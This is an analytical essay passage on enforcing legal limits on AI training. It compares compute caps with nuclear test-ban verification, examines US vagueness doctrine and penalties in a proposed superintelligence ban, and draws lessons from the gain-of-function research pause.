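The negotiators had foreseen part of the problem. Designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. They also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have helped a lot in determining the value of a. But the exchange was to follow ratification, which the United States put off largely because of doubts about verification. In the meantime each government said it would respect the limit.

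The argument eased only when scientists got access to each other's test sites. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's team measure one of its explosions with a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing reveals the yield. American officials put the error of this method at about 30%, compared with a factor of two for their seismic estimates. In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that allowed such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty finally came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test.

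The drafters of a compute limit could avoid much of this by agreeing on both the number and how to count it, and by exchanging calibration data at the start. Each country might train a small reference model while the other's inspectors watched, so the inspectors could learn how a known number of operations appears in the power readings and job logs. A small tolerance, perhaps 5%, would also be sensible to cover honest differences in counting. Developers can stop a run at 10^24 FLOP, so they need less leeway than bomb designers, who can't stop an explosion at 150 kilotons.

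In other ways the comparison understates how hard it would be to enforce a limit on AI training. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but a training run sends out no such signal. The two governments tested at a handful of known sites, while training can take place in any large data centre. The capability that a given number of FLOP produces also rises as methods improve, whereas a kiloton is a fixed measure. Most importantly, a test of 170 kilotons was hardly more dangerous than one of 150, so the United States could tolerate some doubt about compliance. Anyone who thinks, as MIRI does, that a single forbidden model could cause human extinction can't wait sixteen years for better measurements or overlook a breach or two each year.

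### Fair notice in American criminal law

Nobody went to prison over the Soviet tests. At least in the United States, a government that wants to imprison its own citizens has to define the offence more carefully. The constitutional guarantee of due process requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid, and courts strike down those that don't as "void for vagueness".

The leading case on vague laws is Connally v. General Construction Company (1926). Oklahoma required companies working for the state to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality or face a fine or jail. The Supreme Court objected that workers in one place earn a range of wages and that a locality has no definite boundary, so an employer could not know which wage to match or how far away to look for it. The Court held that a law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily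 guess at its meaning". Later decisions also objected that a vague law lets police, prosecutors and juries choose for themselves whom to punish.

Johnson v. United States (2015) is closer to the problem with AI. A federal law lengthened the sentences of gun offenders who had earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury. To apply it, judges had to imagine an ordinary example of each crime and estimate its risk. The Supreme Court struck the clause down, but it did not object to laws under which a jury judges how risky a defendant's actual conduct was.

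Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has both faults. One of its definitions covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", in the wording of the sponsors' release reposted by Orlando Advocate. A developer would have to guess which humans and which domains, much as the Oklahoma employer had to guess about wages and localities. The other definition, an AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, resembles the clause in Johnson. A jury would have to imagine a catastrophe that never happened and estimate whether the model could have caused it.

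The sponsors could draw some good replies from Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), in which the Supreme Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in laws that regulate business, because companies can study the law in advance and ask the regulator what it means. But the Court is stricter about laws with criminal penalties, and strictest about laws that may restrict speech. Villasenor saw a good, though untested, argument that the First Amendment protects a company's right to train a model on lawfully obtained data. If a court agreed, Flipside would help the sponsors much less.

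Another reply is that the bill punishes only people who knew they were taking a risk. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who "recklessly" violate the law. That seems to spare ordinary engineers. The Supreme Court has often said that requiring proof of a defendant's state of mind makes a vague law fairer. It said so in McFadden v. United States (2015) about a law against drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones, which required prosecutors to prove a certain kind of knowledge.

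But recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, which is hard to apply as a test when nobody can say where the line is. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that they expect to build superintelligence, perhaps within a few years. Under a broad reading, each of them might be reckless whenever their company starts a large training run, while a narrow reading could let a developer escape conviction by commissioning a report that found the danger small.

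Finally, defendants can't complain that a law is vague if what they did was plainly illegal under it. Somebody who trained a model that outperformed every expert in every field couldn't use this defence, though by then the model itself might be a more serious concern than the prosecution.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

The bill's penalties make these doubts more serious. A person could get up to 20 years in prison, which the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders likens to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable as to the danger, but a nuclear offense is easier to define because experts can weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment.

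A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide adds that the company could forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved in the violation.

Reviving a company after a wrongful conviction is much harder than releasing a prisoner. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, after its staff had destroyed documents about the energy company Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies in the United States, and almost all of its employees left. Almost nothing remained of it by 2005, when the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that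 anyone knew they were doing wrong. A prosecutor who remembers this may well hesitate to seek to dissolve OpenAI or Google over a disputed reading of "most domains".

The bill would also punish attempts to "circumvent" its bans. This is meant to catch evasion, but it makes the bill's one clear limit, the pause on training with 10^25 or more operations, less certain. If a company deliberately stops at 9.9 × 10^24, it has stayed under the limit, but a prosecutor might still call that circumvention. Congress could fix this by stating that staying below the limit is lawful unless the developer has hidden or divided a training run.

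With that change, a charge of breaking the compute pause would probably survive a vagueness challenge if the law also specified how to count compute. A charge of building superintelligence might well be dismissed as too vague unless the model far exceeded human ability. The threat of prison would therefore depend mostly on the compute pause, which the bill's sponsors describe as temporary.

### When an agency supplies the number

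The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could remove much of the vagueness by issuing a specific rule. For example, the rule could count a model as superintelligent if it scores higher than the median professional on at least 11 of 20 named tests. Developers would then know what the definition was, even if they thought it foolish.

American courts have long allowed criminal penalties for breaking an agency's rules, as long as Congress creates the offence and gives the agency a principle to follow. In United States v. Grimaud (1911), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of shepherds who had grazed sheep on a forest reserve without the permit that the Agriculture Secretary's rules required. In Touby v. United States (1991), it let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances. A department would be doing something similar if it added dangerous capabilities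 to a list as evidence came in.

Congress would have to expressly give the agency the power to define the term. Since 2024, courts have interpreted unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to the agency, unless Congress has given the agency that decision. If Congress has to approve each new number, as in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the number is hard to challenge in court because Congress will have adopted it. But approval could take months or years, while training methods keep improving.

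No rule can make past conduct criminal, so a developer who finished training in March could not go to prison under a definition issued in June, though the department might still forbid the model's release. The department wouldn't yet exist when the bill became law. Until it had staff and rules, the ban on superintelligence would depend on the statute's wording, and the full penalties would apply.

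A precise rule gives developers fair notice, but it does not remove measurement error. If a model narrowly exceeds the limit on a faulty benchmark, the prosecutor still has to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt. Proving a breach is easier when the limit is a count of operations rather than a benchmark score.

Regulators could make the offence clearer still by punishing disobedience to an order instead of the training itself. An official who judged a run too dangerous would order the company to stop, and the company would commit a crime only if it carried on. The standard behind the order could then be fairly loose, because the company would know exactly which run to stop and could appeal. MIRI's draft already gives its agency the power to pause a run. But officials can only stop a run they know about, so this approach depends on reporting duties, which do need a numerical threshold.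 Companies could also ask for a ruling before they start a run, as taxpayers can with an unusual transaction.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has already paused some biology research based on predictions of what it might produce. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for certain gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make the virus more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The White House asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

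Researchers couldn't run an experiment to find out whether the pause covered it, so the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, had to judge from the research plans. It stopped 18 projects at first, and the total reached 21, according to press reports at the end of the pause. Some were far from what the White House feared. For example, ordinary mice don't get ill from MERS, so researchers who wanted to test vaccines and drugs were adapting the virus to mice, which makes it more harmful in a mammal. NIH eventually exempted ten of the 21 projects, according to the same reports. Either the wording covered much more than intended, or exemptions were easy to get.

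NIH replaced the prediction with a numerical limit for one project. In 2016 it let EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, continue working with a laboratory in Wuhan on altered bat coronaviruses, on condition that it stop and report if any of them grew more than ten times as much as the original virus. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018 and disputed that the data showed such growth. The dispute was therefore about what the researchers had measured and when they had reported it, rather than what they should have expected. That is probably an improvement, but the researchers still held the evidence.

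The pause ended in December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it. In May 2025 President Trump introduced a new definition in an executive order. It covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves one of seven listed outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful. Because the order includes the word "achieves", scientists can come under it through a result they never expected. NIH asked researchers to identify their own affected projects, and that summer it suspended dozens, including studies of tuberculosis. The order gave officials 120 days to write a detailed policy, but they missed the September 2025 deadline.

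An AI regulator could copy the case-by-case review, since there are probably few enough frontier training runs in a year for experts to examine each plan. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" would transfer less well. Most virologists aren't trying to make a virus more dangerous, so the phrase covers only a minority of their work. Developers start nearly every large run to get a more capable model, so it would cover nearly all of them unless the regulator named particular skills, which are the hardest thing to predict. NIH could also enforce the pause by withholding money, without having to prove a breach to a jury. AI companies pay for their own training, and the 2014 pause was only voluntary for researchers who funded their own work.
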